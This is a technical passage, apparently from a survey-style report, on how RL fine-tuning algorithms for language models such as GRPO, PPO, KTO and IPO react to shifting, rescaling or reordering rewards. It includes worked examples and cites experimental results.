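Developers can introduce this effect by accident. If a judge grades each reasoning step from 0 to 1 and the reward is the sum, an extra step can never lower the reward, and if the grades run from −1 to 0, it can never raise it. Averaging the grades makes the constant harmless again, although the model can then improve its score by leaving out its weaker steps. A developer who wants short answers may penalize each token on purpose. That penalty is part of the feedback, and training should respond to it.

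### The same average update but a different run

In practice, a training run updates on particular samples instead of the average. If two possible answers have rewards of 1 and 0.5 and there is no baseline, sampling the worse answer makes it more likely, because its reward is positive. If the baseline is the policy's current average reward, which lies between 0.5 and 1, either sample moves the policy toward the better answer. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) extends this to any finite number of options with fixed rewards and a single best option. Training converges to the best option with or without the baseline. With the baseline, every update after some point raises the best option's probability, whereas without it that probability falls infinitely often if some other option has a positive reward.

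Large models don't always recover from such setbacks. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), removing the baseline gave every response a negative weight, and the policy collapsed into producing random tokens. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes a different problem in a common implementation of PPO. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step shifts the value network's target by c/(1 − γ), or 100 when c = 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The value network's updates then become very large. Because they share a size limit with the policy's updates, the policy hardly learns.

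Subtracting the group mean prevents these problems, but if all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the remaining groups. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. A group of eight with at least one success has a mean of at least 0.125, so a correct answer gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of the ideal 0.9. Across all groups, including the uniform ones, the average error is zero. The bias therefore matters most if developers discard uniform groups and sample others in their place.

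Experiments with pass/fail rewards show how much a constant can matter. If correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones 0, and there is no baseline, only correct answers produce updates. Subtracting 1 changes the scores to 0 and −1, so only incorrect answers produce updates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of training on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. It measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers alone improved Pass@1 but did worse than the untrained model for k above 8. Training on incorrect answers alone improved Pass@1 about as much as GRPO did, and generally had the best results at k = 256. With Qwen3-4B, training on incorrect answers alone reached a Pass@1 of 94.0%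 on the MATH test set, against 93.9% for GRPO, while training on correct answers alone gave no improvement.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect on other tokens. Raising the probability of a token in a correct answer lowers the probability of all its alternatives, including those that would have led to other correct answers. When training instead lowers the probability of a token in an incorrect answer, the probability it loses goes to the alternatives, mostly those the model already favored.

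The policy-gradient derivation implies that the two kinds of training should match on average if training is strictly on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from its own current responses. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this on science questions by replacing GRPO's group mean with a constant of 0 or 1. Under strictly on-policy training, both versions had about the same Pass@1 as standard GRPO. Zhu and colleagues made several updates per batch, so some of their responses came from a slightly older model. The two results may also conflict less than they appear to, because Zhu and colleagues found the largest differences in Pass@k at high values of k.

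A further explanation involves the optimizer. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that every update also changes the probabilities of tokens the model did not sample. Reinforcing a response lowers them slightly, and penalizing one raises them. If the advantages in a group sum to zero, these changes cancel. Otherwise a remainder is left, tiny for improbable tokens. But Adam, the optimizer most developers use, rescales the steps for different parameters to a similar size, so the tiny remainder becomes a full step in a direction set by the sign of the sum. In their experiments, extra weight on successes made the model's output distribution collapse onto fewer options, and extra weight on failures spread it out. They recommend keeping the two in balance and adding weight to failures only when the distribution starts to collapse. Their 7-billion-parameter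 runs weighted failures two to three times as heavily as balance would require, and their 32-billion-parameter run only 1.25 times.

### Responses from an older policy

Generating and grading responses takes time, so developers often train on responses that an earlier version of the model wrote. The constant then changes even the average update. Suppose the earlier version gave answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current model gives each half the time. Both answers have a reward of 0, so nothing should change. If the developer adds 1 to both rewards, the updates favor A because A is more common in the data than in the current model's answers. The average push on the model's raw scores (logits) is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. Subtracting 1 instead reverses both signs.

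*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that adding a positive constant to the reward pulls the policy toward the older one, as a KL penalty would, and that adding a negative constant pushes it away. The push away can be destructive because the policy can keep improving the training objective indefinitely by driving the probability of some old response toward zero.

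Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the result of training changes abruptly when the baseline reaches the average reward of the older policy that generated the responses. In their theory, a baseline below that average leads to a better policy that still gives many different responses, while a baseline at or above it usually leads to a policy that gives a single response, which may not be the best one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and −1, updating the policy that generated the responses only every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the group mean, but training was much more stable when the baseline was 0.1 lower.

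Cao and colleagues explain why the mean can fail as a baseline. Without a KL penalty or a correction for the age of the data, training that reaches the best policy generally moves away from it, whatever the baseline. With a KL penalty, training can stay there. In the three-response example, the penalized reward at the optimum is 0.309 for every response, so a baseline of 0.309 produces no update, whichever responses the older model generated. A lower baseline makes the policy partly imitate the old data, which they show can be useful caution. Their guarantee otherwise requires data that cover everything any candidate policy might write. With the lower baseline, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, provided that the amount by which the baseline is lowered shrinks as the data grow. The theory assumes that each step has a predictable result, which is true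 of writing text but often not of using tools.

Sometimes a higher baseline works better, however. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes training on samples from a distribution that produces mostly bad outputs. The less bad outputs scored above the samples' mean reward, so the model learned to produce them. Raising the baseline helped. Le Roux and colleagues also got better results when failures had more weight than successes. Their method reduces the penalty on an incorrect response as the model becomes less likely to give it. They varied the baseline on grade-school mathematics problems, using datasets in which 10% or 50% of the answers were correct. In both cases, accuracy was highest when correct answers had about 10–20% of the total weight. With half the answers correct and rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of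 0.7 gives correct answers 15% of the weight.

The best offset therefore depends on where the responses came from and how the algorithm treats failures. The algorithm can still be invariant to a constant that annotators add to every reward. If a developer subtracts the group mean and then applies an offset such as 0.1, adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, even with old data. If the algorithm uses the raw rewards, the offset depends on where the annotators happened to put the zero of the rating scale.

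### When zero has a meaning

Adding a constant can also cause harm if it is added to the rewards for only some outcomes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one −1, and declining to answer 0. The model should then answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Adding 1 to all three rewards preserves this threshold. But suppose annotators grade only the answers, and the software gives 0 whenever the model declines. If the annotators' scale moves up by 1, the rewards become 2, 0 and 0, and guessing is never worse than declining. If the scale moves down by 1, they become 0, −2 and 0, and the model never gains by answering.

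Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) deliberately uses a score whose zero point matters. It trains a separate model to assign each response a cost, which is positive if the response is harmful, and then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Comparing which response is more harmful doesn't determine which cost should be zero, so annotators also label each response as harmful or harmless. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises λ while the average cost is above zero. Adding 1 to every cost wouldn't change the best policy for a given λ, but λ would keep rising until the model met a much stricter standard, or indefinitely if it couldn't.

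Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from responses that people have individually labeled as desirable or undesirable. It uses an idea from prospect theory, that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO estimates its reference point from the policy's current divergence from the reference model and subtracts it from a response's implied reward, log(π/π_ref). An S-shaped curve converts the difference into a value. For a desirable response 0.5 above the reference point, the value is 0.62 on a standard logistic curve. Adding 1 to the implied reward but not to the reference point raises the value to 0.82, where the curve is flatter, so the response has less effect on training.

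Adding a constant to the reward can also change training when the algorithm uses a fixed pass mark. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that when GRPO uses graded rewards, an incorrect answer can have a positive advantage because the others in its group are worse. If four incorrect answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the last one is 0.1 above the mean, so training makes it more likely. CoRPO uses the group mean or a fixed minimum as its baseline, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 0.5, all four answers have negative advantages. If someone adds 5 to the grades but leaves the minimum at 0.5, the baseline is the group mean again, and the last answer has a positive advantage.

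### Where to require the invariance

Adding a constant to the reward should not affect training when the feedback consists of comparisons and each response has a single reward. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, and the model doesn't influence which prompts it gets, this should hold even when the constant differs between prompts. Ignoring the constant loses no information. A developer can easily test the requirement by adding 5 to every reward, rerunning the first few updates with the same random seed, and checking that the resulting models are the same up to rounding error.

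Invariance to an added constant discards the absolute level of the scores. GRPO makes no update when eight answers to a prompt all score 1 out of 10, or when all eight score 9. This is reasonable, since equal scores give no basis for favoring one answer over another. The developer may still want to know that the model fails on the low-scoring prompt, and can use absolute scores to choose training prompts or decide where better example answers are needed.

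For rewards that accumulate over steps, a developer should require only invariance to potential-based shaping, because adding a constant at each step changes the incentive to make episodes longer or shorter. Where the feedback includes a fixed point, such as a safety threshold or the value of declining to answer, the result of training should change if the rewards move relative to that point, but not if the developer shifts both by the same amount.

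## Multiplying the reward by a constant

Multiplying the rewards for a prompt by a positive constant widens or narrows the gaps between responses, whereas adding a constant leaves them unchanged. For numerical grades, multiplying can be just a change of unit, such as moving from a 10-point scale to a 100-point one. The unit of Bradley–Terry rewards comes from how inconsistent the annotators are, so ignoring it needs further justification. Changing the unit affects KL-penalized training but not GRPO's advantages, which also lose differences that a developer may want to keep.

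### The reward scale and the KL penalty

In KL-penalized training, multiplying both the rewards and the KL coefficient β by 10 multiplies the objective by 10 for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In the closed-form optimum, the reward appears only in the ratio r/β.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant while keeping β fixed changes the tradeoff between reward and closeness to the reference model, and so changes how far the policy moves. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. Training raises the probability of the better response from 50% to 73%. If we double the rewards, the probability rises to 88%, and the KL divergence from the reference model grows from 0.11 to 0.33. Halving β instead would have the same effect.

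A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best model will therefore compensate for a change of unit without noticing it. The change goes uncorrected if the developer instead copies β from a project with a different rating scale. Limiting the KL divergence instead of penalizing it avoids the problem. If the developer maximizes the expected reward with a divergence of at most 0.11, the better response gets a probability of 73% whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 100 and 0.

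With Bradley–Terry rewards and β = 1, the policy's odds of giving one response over another equal the reference model's odds times the annotators' odds of preferring it. If annotators prefer a response 73% of the time and the reference model is indifferent, the policy gives it 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, a common choice for DPO, the annotators' odds are raised to the tenth power, and the policy gives the preferred response more than 99.9% of the time. More consistent annotators would also move the policy further from the reference model, which seems right only if their earlier inconsistency reflected real doubt and not haste.

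### One factor for all prompts or one for each

Multiplying all rewards by the same factor preserves the relative importance of different prompts, but giving each prompt its own factor does not. Suppose a good answer to a question about a drug overdose earns 10 and a bad one 0, while a good answer to a question about a film earns 1 and a bad one 0. If all the rewards are multiplied by 10, the gap between good and bad answers is still ten times as large for the overdose question, but if only the film rewards are multiplied by 10, the two gaps become equal.

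GRPO's advantages are invariant to both changes, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 gives 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, and dividing by it gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. If the reward for a correct response were 10 instead, the differences would be 7.5 and −2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, so the advantages would be the same.

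Developers can also skip the division, or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch after subtracting each group's mean. Here are the advantages for one good and one bad answer to each of the two questions.

| Division | Overdose question | Film question | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and −5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | Neither kind of factor |
| By each group's standard deviation | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | A separate factor for each prompt |
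| By the batch's standard deviation | 1.41 and −1.41 | 0.14 and −0.14 | One factor for all prompts |

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the ratio of ten to one, but the size of each advantage now depends on which other prompts are in the batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these statistics can be noisy when the batch is small.

Ignoring each prompt's scale makes the advantages jump when nearly equal rewards become equal. Two responses with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 get advantages of −1 and 1, just like two with rewards of 0 and 1. If the second reward drops to 0.500, both advantages become zero. Any rule that ignores scale completely must have such a jump, because multiplying by a small enough factor brings any set of rewards arbitrarily close to equal without changing the advantages. Implementations usually add a small constant ε to the standard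 deviation, which smooths the jump but makes the invariance approximate.

Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation matters most when a judge gives graded scores, because a small spread may be mostly noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The division gives both groups about the same advantages. The paper's method instead subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed factor of 6. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, this led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. But the fixed factor also changes the size of the updates, so the test does not isolate the effect of the division.

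### What the division makes GRPO maximize

With right-or-wrong rewards, we can derive GRPO's objective. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Without the division, the average update is proportional to ∇p, so training raises the success rate. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so in a large group the division turns the average update into

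∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇ 2·arcsin(√p)

The two sides are equal because the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)). Davis and Recht (2025) use this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* to show that GRPO approximately maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average of p.

The derivative is the weight GRPO gives to a small improvement in a prompt's success rate. It is 1/0.5 = 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time, and 1/0.218 = 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. Raising a success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to the objective, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. The weight is symmetric around 50%, so a prompt the model solves 95% of the time also gets 4.6. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that 2·arcsin(√p) is the variance-stabilizing transform for proportions, meaning that with a fixed number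 of trials, estimates of 2·arcsin(√p) are about equally noisy for most values of p. The division therefore equalizes noise across prompts, but it does not obviously weight them by how much they matter.

Small groups weaken the effect. At a 5% success rate, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for groups of any size. For groups of eight, it implies weights of 1.86 at a success rate of 50% and 2.47 at 5%, so the harder prompt gets 1.3 times the weight instead of 2.3 times.

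Bay and Yearick also applied their formulas to Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation would raise the share of the training signal from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The hardest quarter of the simulated prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, because the standard deviation is at most 0.5, the division also makes every update at least twice as large, which may account for some of the difference. The simulation also gave each prompt its own parameter, so progress on one prompt could not affect another, unlike in a language model.

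If a model can learn to answer every prompt correctly, the choice of objective doesn't affect the optimum. Davis and Recht note that maximizing p, the probability of a correct answer, or any increasing function of p gives correct answers a total probability of 1. The choice matters if prompts compete for the model's capacity or training stops early. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other such function, to p itself.

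If training includes a KL penalty, the division also changes the penalty's strength relative to the reward. Apart from the overall step size, dividing the reward part of an update by 0.218 has the same effect as multiplying β by 0.218. The relative penalty is therefore weakest on the prompts where the rewards vary least.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the group mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation or by response length. With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective is then the average success rate again, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms.

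When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO substantially shortened its incorrect answers. They removed both divisions at once, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 also omits the division by the standard deviation.

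The extra weight is a bias only if the average success rate is the right goal. GRPO emphasizes problems the model has almost mastered as much as problems it rarely solves, so a developer who wants to emphasize only the rarely solved ones would do better to choose the weights directly. The division also does not correct the bias, discussed earlier, from discarding groups with uniform rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that the normalized advantage of a correct answer is still too small if the success rate is below 1/G. At a success rate of 10%, for example, it should be 3.0, but in a group of eight it is at most 2.65.

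### Overconfident predictions

The division can also change which response is best for a single prompt. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model reports the true probability.

Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of a "yes". A minimal model learned which of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, to report for each category. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The researchers took the outcomes from real experiments and tested the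 model on genes they had left out of training.

They measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, giving fuller bins more weight. They tested PPO, RLOO, and GRPO with and without the division. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments |
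|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the artificial questions, GRPO drove predictions to 1% whenever the true probability was below one half and to 99% whenever it was above. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this problem, because all four methods were almost equally accurate. They put about 75% of their predictions on the right side of 50% on the artificial questions, and 67–68% on the gene experiments.

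This happens because all the responses in a group share one observed outcome. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 95%. If the outcome is "yes", the rewards are −0.36 and −0.05, so the 95% prediction scores 0.31 higher. If the outcome is "no", the rewards are −1.20 and −3.00, so it scores 1.79 lower. Without the division, the 95% prediction has an average advantage of −0.16, because its losses are less frequent than its gains but much larger. With the division, its advantage is 1 after a "yes" and −1 after a "no", for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training therefore makes the model more overconfident.

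Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by one fixed number would not have caused this harm, since 70% would still be the best prediction. But GRPO calculates its factor from a single group, and the factor depends on which outcome occurred. Other feedback that varies between gradings could cause the same problem. For instance, if a randomly chosen annotator scores each group, a mild preference held by most annotators could outweigh a strong objection from a few.

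Bereket and Leskovec's general derivation assumes large groups, but they found the effect with groups of four in the gene experiment. They deliberately evaluated GRPO late in training, although its reward on validation data had begun to fall early. The 0.292 therefore reflects prolonged training with GRPO, and a developer who stopped earlier might have obtained a better model.

### Experiments in which the division hardly mattered

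Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared four variants of GRPO with different normalization and baselines and found little effect on grade-school mathematics. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 80 steps with each variant, using two random seeds. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while the two seeds for a single variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO was the only variant to beat standard GRPO with both seeds, by 0.3 and 1.8 points.

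Larger experiments have had the same result. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Performance was similar whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all. They chose the batch version, which was marginally better. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's paper on its reasoning model, also reports no significant difference between the methods.

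These results are compatible with the calibration experiment. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, any standard deviation above zero lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies each update by 2 to 3. In the calibration example, the standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.90, and the smaller one always occurred with the outcome that favored the bolder prediction.

Adam removes much of the constant's remaining effect. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 10 hardly changes the steps. But Adam can't correct for a different constant on each prompt, or restore the balance between the reward and a KL penalty when only the reward is multiplied.

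PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how far each batch can change a response's probability. Whether the limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage but not its size, so clipping doesn't make the algorithm more sensitive to the reward scale. Clipping can matter much more than the choice of normalization. When Hou trained on increasingly outdated responses, the runs without clipping lost 3.5 to 6.3 points of accuracy.

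Reward scale was a familiar problem in earlier deep reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that very large advantages make updates too large, while tiny ones can make them vanish. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, which had to learn games with very different scores, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. One learning rate then worked for all the games, but the agent couldn't distinguish a large reward from a small one.

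Insensitivity to scale can also protect training from a noisy grader. If an automatic checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the average reward gap between correct and incorrect answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Hou's model still achieved 91% of the usual improvement with one seed and 106% with the other. Hou credits both Adam and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but Adam is probably the main reason. The noisy rewards are still zeros and ones, so at a success rate of 50%, for example, their standard deviation remains 0.5 and dividing by it doesn't restore the gap.

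### Several rewards at once

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for correctness and one for format. The unit of each reward then determines its influence. GRPO's division cannot correct this because it happens after the rewards are added. As *Decomposer* (2026) notes, the rewards that vary most can dominate the total even if the developer meant several of them to count.

Liu, Dong and colleagues therefore propose GDPO, which standardizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, and then normalizes the total across the batch. Multiplying any one reward by a constant doesn't change the result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted responses, compared with 30.2%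 and 76.3% for GRPO.

GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses had the correct format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The different reward scales for format and correctness may have contributed. When the responses in a group differ only in format, their rewards differ by 1 point, and the division scales this up to a full-sized update. Without the division, groups whose responses differ in correctness, by up to 6 points, can outweigh the format signal.

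GDPO can give different advantages to responses with the same total reward. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves this in general and presents it as a benefit, because the separate rewards contain more information than their sum. But suppose one response in a group of four is correct but badly formatted, two are incorrect but well formatted, and the fourth is neither correct nor well formatted. If each quality earns a reward of 0 or 1, the first three responses each have a total of 1. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the correct response an advantage of 0.73 and the two well-formatted ones 0.42 each, because correctness is rarer in this group. If the developer valued the two qualities equally, this difference would be a distortion. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a related objection, that standardizing the rewards separately still weights them implicitly.

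Explicit weights don't always work as intended either. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to competition problems were too long. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model maximized it first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

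Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, describe a case in which GRPO's division cancels a weight completely. They gave correct answers a reward between 1 − α and 1, depending on length, so that α set the strength of the preference for short answers. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct and their rewards are spread evenly over this range. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of

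(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

This is the same for α = 0.05 and α = 0.4, so on prompts that the model always answers correctly, a slight preference for brevity affects training as much as a strong one. In their experiment with the division, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy dropped sharply, so they trained without it.

### Which multiplications to ignore

When an algorithm trains on numerical grades, multiplying every reward by the same constant should not change the resulting model. It should not matter whether annotators grade out of 10 or 100, because a common factor contains no information about which responses or prompts matter more. A developer can meet this requirement by dividing all rewards by their typical spread within a group, measured once on the starting model's responses. Unlike a standard deviation recalculated for every batch, this fixed divisor doesn't enlarge small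 differences late in training, when most responses are equally good. The invariance is optional for Bradley–Terry rewards, because a smaller overall scale may reflect real doubt among the annotators.

Invariance to a separate factor for each prompt is useful when a point means different things on different prompts, as it may when one rubric has three criteria and another has twenty. It also prevents a grader from gaining influence by using more extreme scores. But if the rewards do have a common unit, the invariance makes a high-stakes prompt count the same as a trivial one.

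The force of that objection depends on whether the rewards reflect the stakes. Right-or-wrong rewards do not, since a correct answer earns 1 whether the question concerns an overdose or a film. Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently annotators prefer one response to another, and annotators may agree more about a typo than about a subtle medical error. With either kind of reward, a developer who wants training to reflect the stakes has to add them separately, for example by multiplying each prompt's advantages by a weight after the division. Such weights would not prevent the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found, or restore the strength of Arora and Zanette's length penalty.

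Invariance to a separate factor for each prompt should therefore not be a general requirement, and developers should avoid this invariance when rewards are graded, random or made up of several parts. If graders or rubrics use different units, the developer can estimate one scale per grader or rubric from many prompts. This removes the arbitrary units, and a group of eight nearly identical responses still produces only a small update.

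## Keeping only the order of the rewards

An algorithm is order-invariant if it trains the same model when every reward r is replaced with m(r), for any strictly increasing function m. This is a stronger requirement than invariance to adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant. Those changes preserve the ratios between reward gaps, so if A beats B by twice as much as B beats C, it still does afterward. A strictly increasing function can change these ratios and is only guaranteed to preserve the order. In the strongest version of order invariance, m can differ from prompt to prompt.

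When there are only two distinct rewards, an algorithm that is unaffected by shifting and positive scaling is also unaffected by any other change that preserves their order, because any such change to two numbers is a shift combined with a positive scaling. GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards therefore depends only on the order within each group. With three distinct rewards, GRPO also depends on the gaps between them. Changing rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to 1, 0.9 and −1 keeps the order but raises the middle response's advantage from 0 to 0.65.

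### Procedures that only compare rewards

The simplest order-invariant procedure is best-of-n, which samples n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, express the resulting distribution as

n · π(y | x) · C(x, y)ⁿ⁻¹

where C(x, y) is the response's percentile, the share of the model's own responses that it beats, counting a tie as half a win. With n = 4, the best response becomes four times as likely as before, and a response at the median becomes half as likely. The formula assumes that there are no ties and that each individual response is rare.

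A quantilizer also uses expected utility only to rank the available actions. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in *New paper* (2015). It responds to the worry that an agent told to make as much money as possible on the stock market might cause a crash if its goal doesn't mention crashes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, keeps the top fraction q by expected utility, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula that divides the remaining probability among actions tied at the cutoff. For three equally likely actions with values of 1, 0 and −1 and q = 1/2, the best gets a probability of 2/3, the middle one 1/3 and the worst 0. These probabilities stay the same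 if the middle value rises to 0.9, because the order of the actions doesn't change.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If a disastrous action has a probability of one in 10,000 in the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it with a probability of at most one in 1,000, however high its score under a faulty utility function. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting optimization in this way will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

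Developers can also make KL-penalized training depend only on the order of the rewards by using percentiles as rewards. Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 responses from the reference model for each training prompt. The new reward for a response was the share of those 100 that it beat. With 95% probability, this share is within 0.14 of the true percentile for every possible response. The estimation error doesn't affect the invariance, because applying an increasing function to the original rewards leaves all 100 comparisons unchanged.

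In experiments with Google's PaLM 2, this method beat the starting model more often than competing methods did at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and did about as well as them on summarization. But the main measure was also a win rate, which counts a narrow loss and a terrible one equally, so it could not show the harm that ignoring intensity might do.

Percentiles also make the normalizing sum Z(x) easy to calculate. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) relies on the percentiles of the reference model's responses being spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Z(x) equal to β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, or 1.718 when β = 1. Because Z(x) is known, a developer can train on the score of a single response, whereas DPO has to compare two responses to cancel Z(x).

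Training on percentiles still needs gaps between rewards, but the gap between two responses is now the share of the reference model's responses that fall between them. If the reference model mostly writes answers of nearly the same quality, trivial differences among those answers take up most of the percentile scale.

### The KL-penalized optimum and IPO

The ordinary KL-penalized optimum is not order-invariant because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, it is sensitive even to the scale of the rewards.

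Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a less obvious case, because it works with preference probabilities instead of rewards. It belongs to a family called Ψ-preference optimization, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, the family applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to preference probabilities and maximizes the result with a KL penalty. If Ψ converts probabilities to log-odds and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the ordinary optimum, since the log-odds are the differences between rewards. IPO leaves the probabilities as they are. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its optimum as

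π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p̄(y)/τ)

where p̄(y) is the probability that annotators prefer y to a random response from some fixed policy, and τ plays the role of β. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the reference model as the fixed policy, so that p̄(y) is an average win rate against its responses.

Whether IPO is order-invariant therefore depends on the annotators. If they always choose the response with the higher reward, p̄ is the percentile, and any order-preserving change to the rewards leaves it the same. If they make Bradley–Terry errors, narrowing the gap between two rewards makes their choices less consistent, and IPO's optimum changes. The table shows the probability of response B when A has a reward of 1 and C has −1. All three are equally likely under the reference model, β and τ are 1, and IPO's annotators make Bradley–Terry errors.

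| Procedure | B's reward is 0 | B's reward is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized optimum | 0.245 | 0.444 |
| IPO | 0.329 | 0.368 |
| KL-penalized optimum with percentiles | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Best of two | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 0.333 | 0.333 |

IPO's optimum changes less than the ordinary optimum because win rates stay between 0 and 1. This bound also limits the effect of a response that wins every comparison, whose Bradley–Terry reward would be pushed toward infinity.

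*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that even the ordinary optimum achieves a higher expected true reward than the reference model when trained on any reward with the correct order. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, but the developer trains on 1, 0.9 and −1. The expected true reward rises from 0 to 0.42, whereas training on the true rewards would raise it to 0.575.

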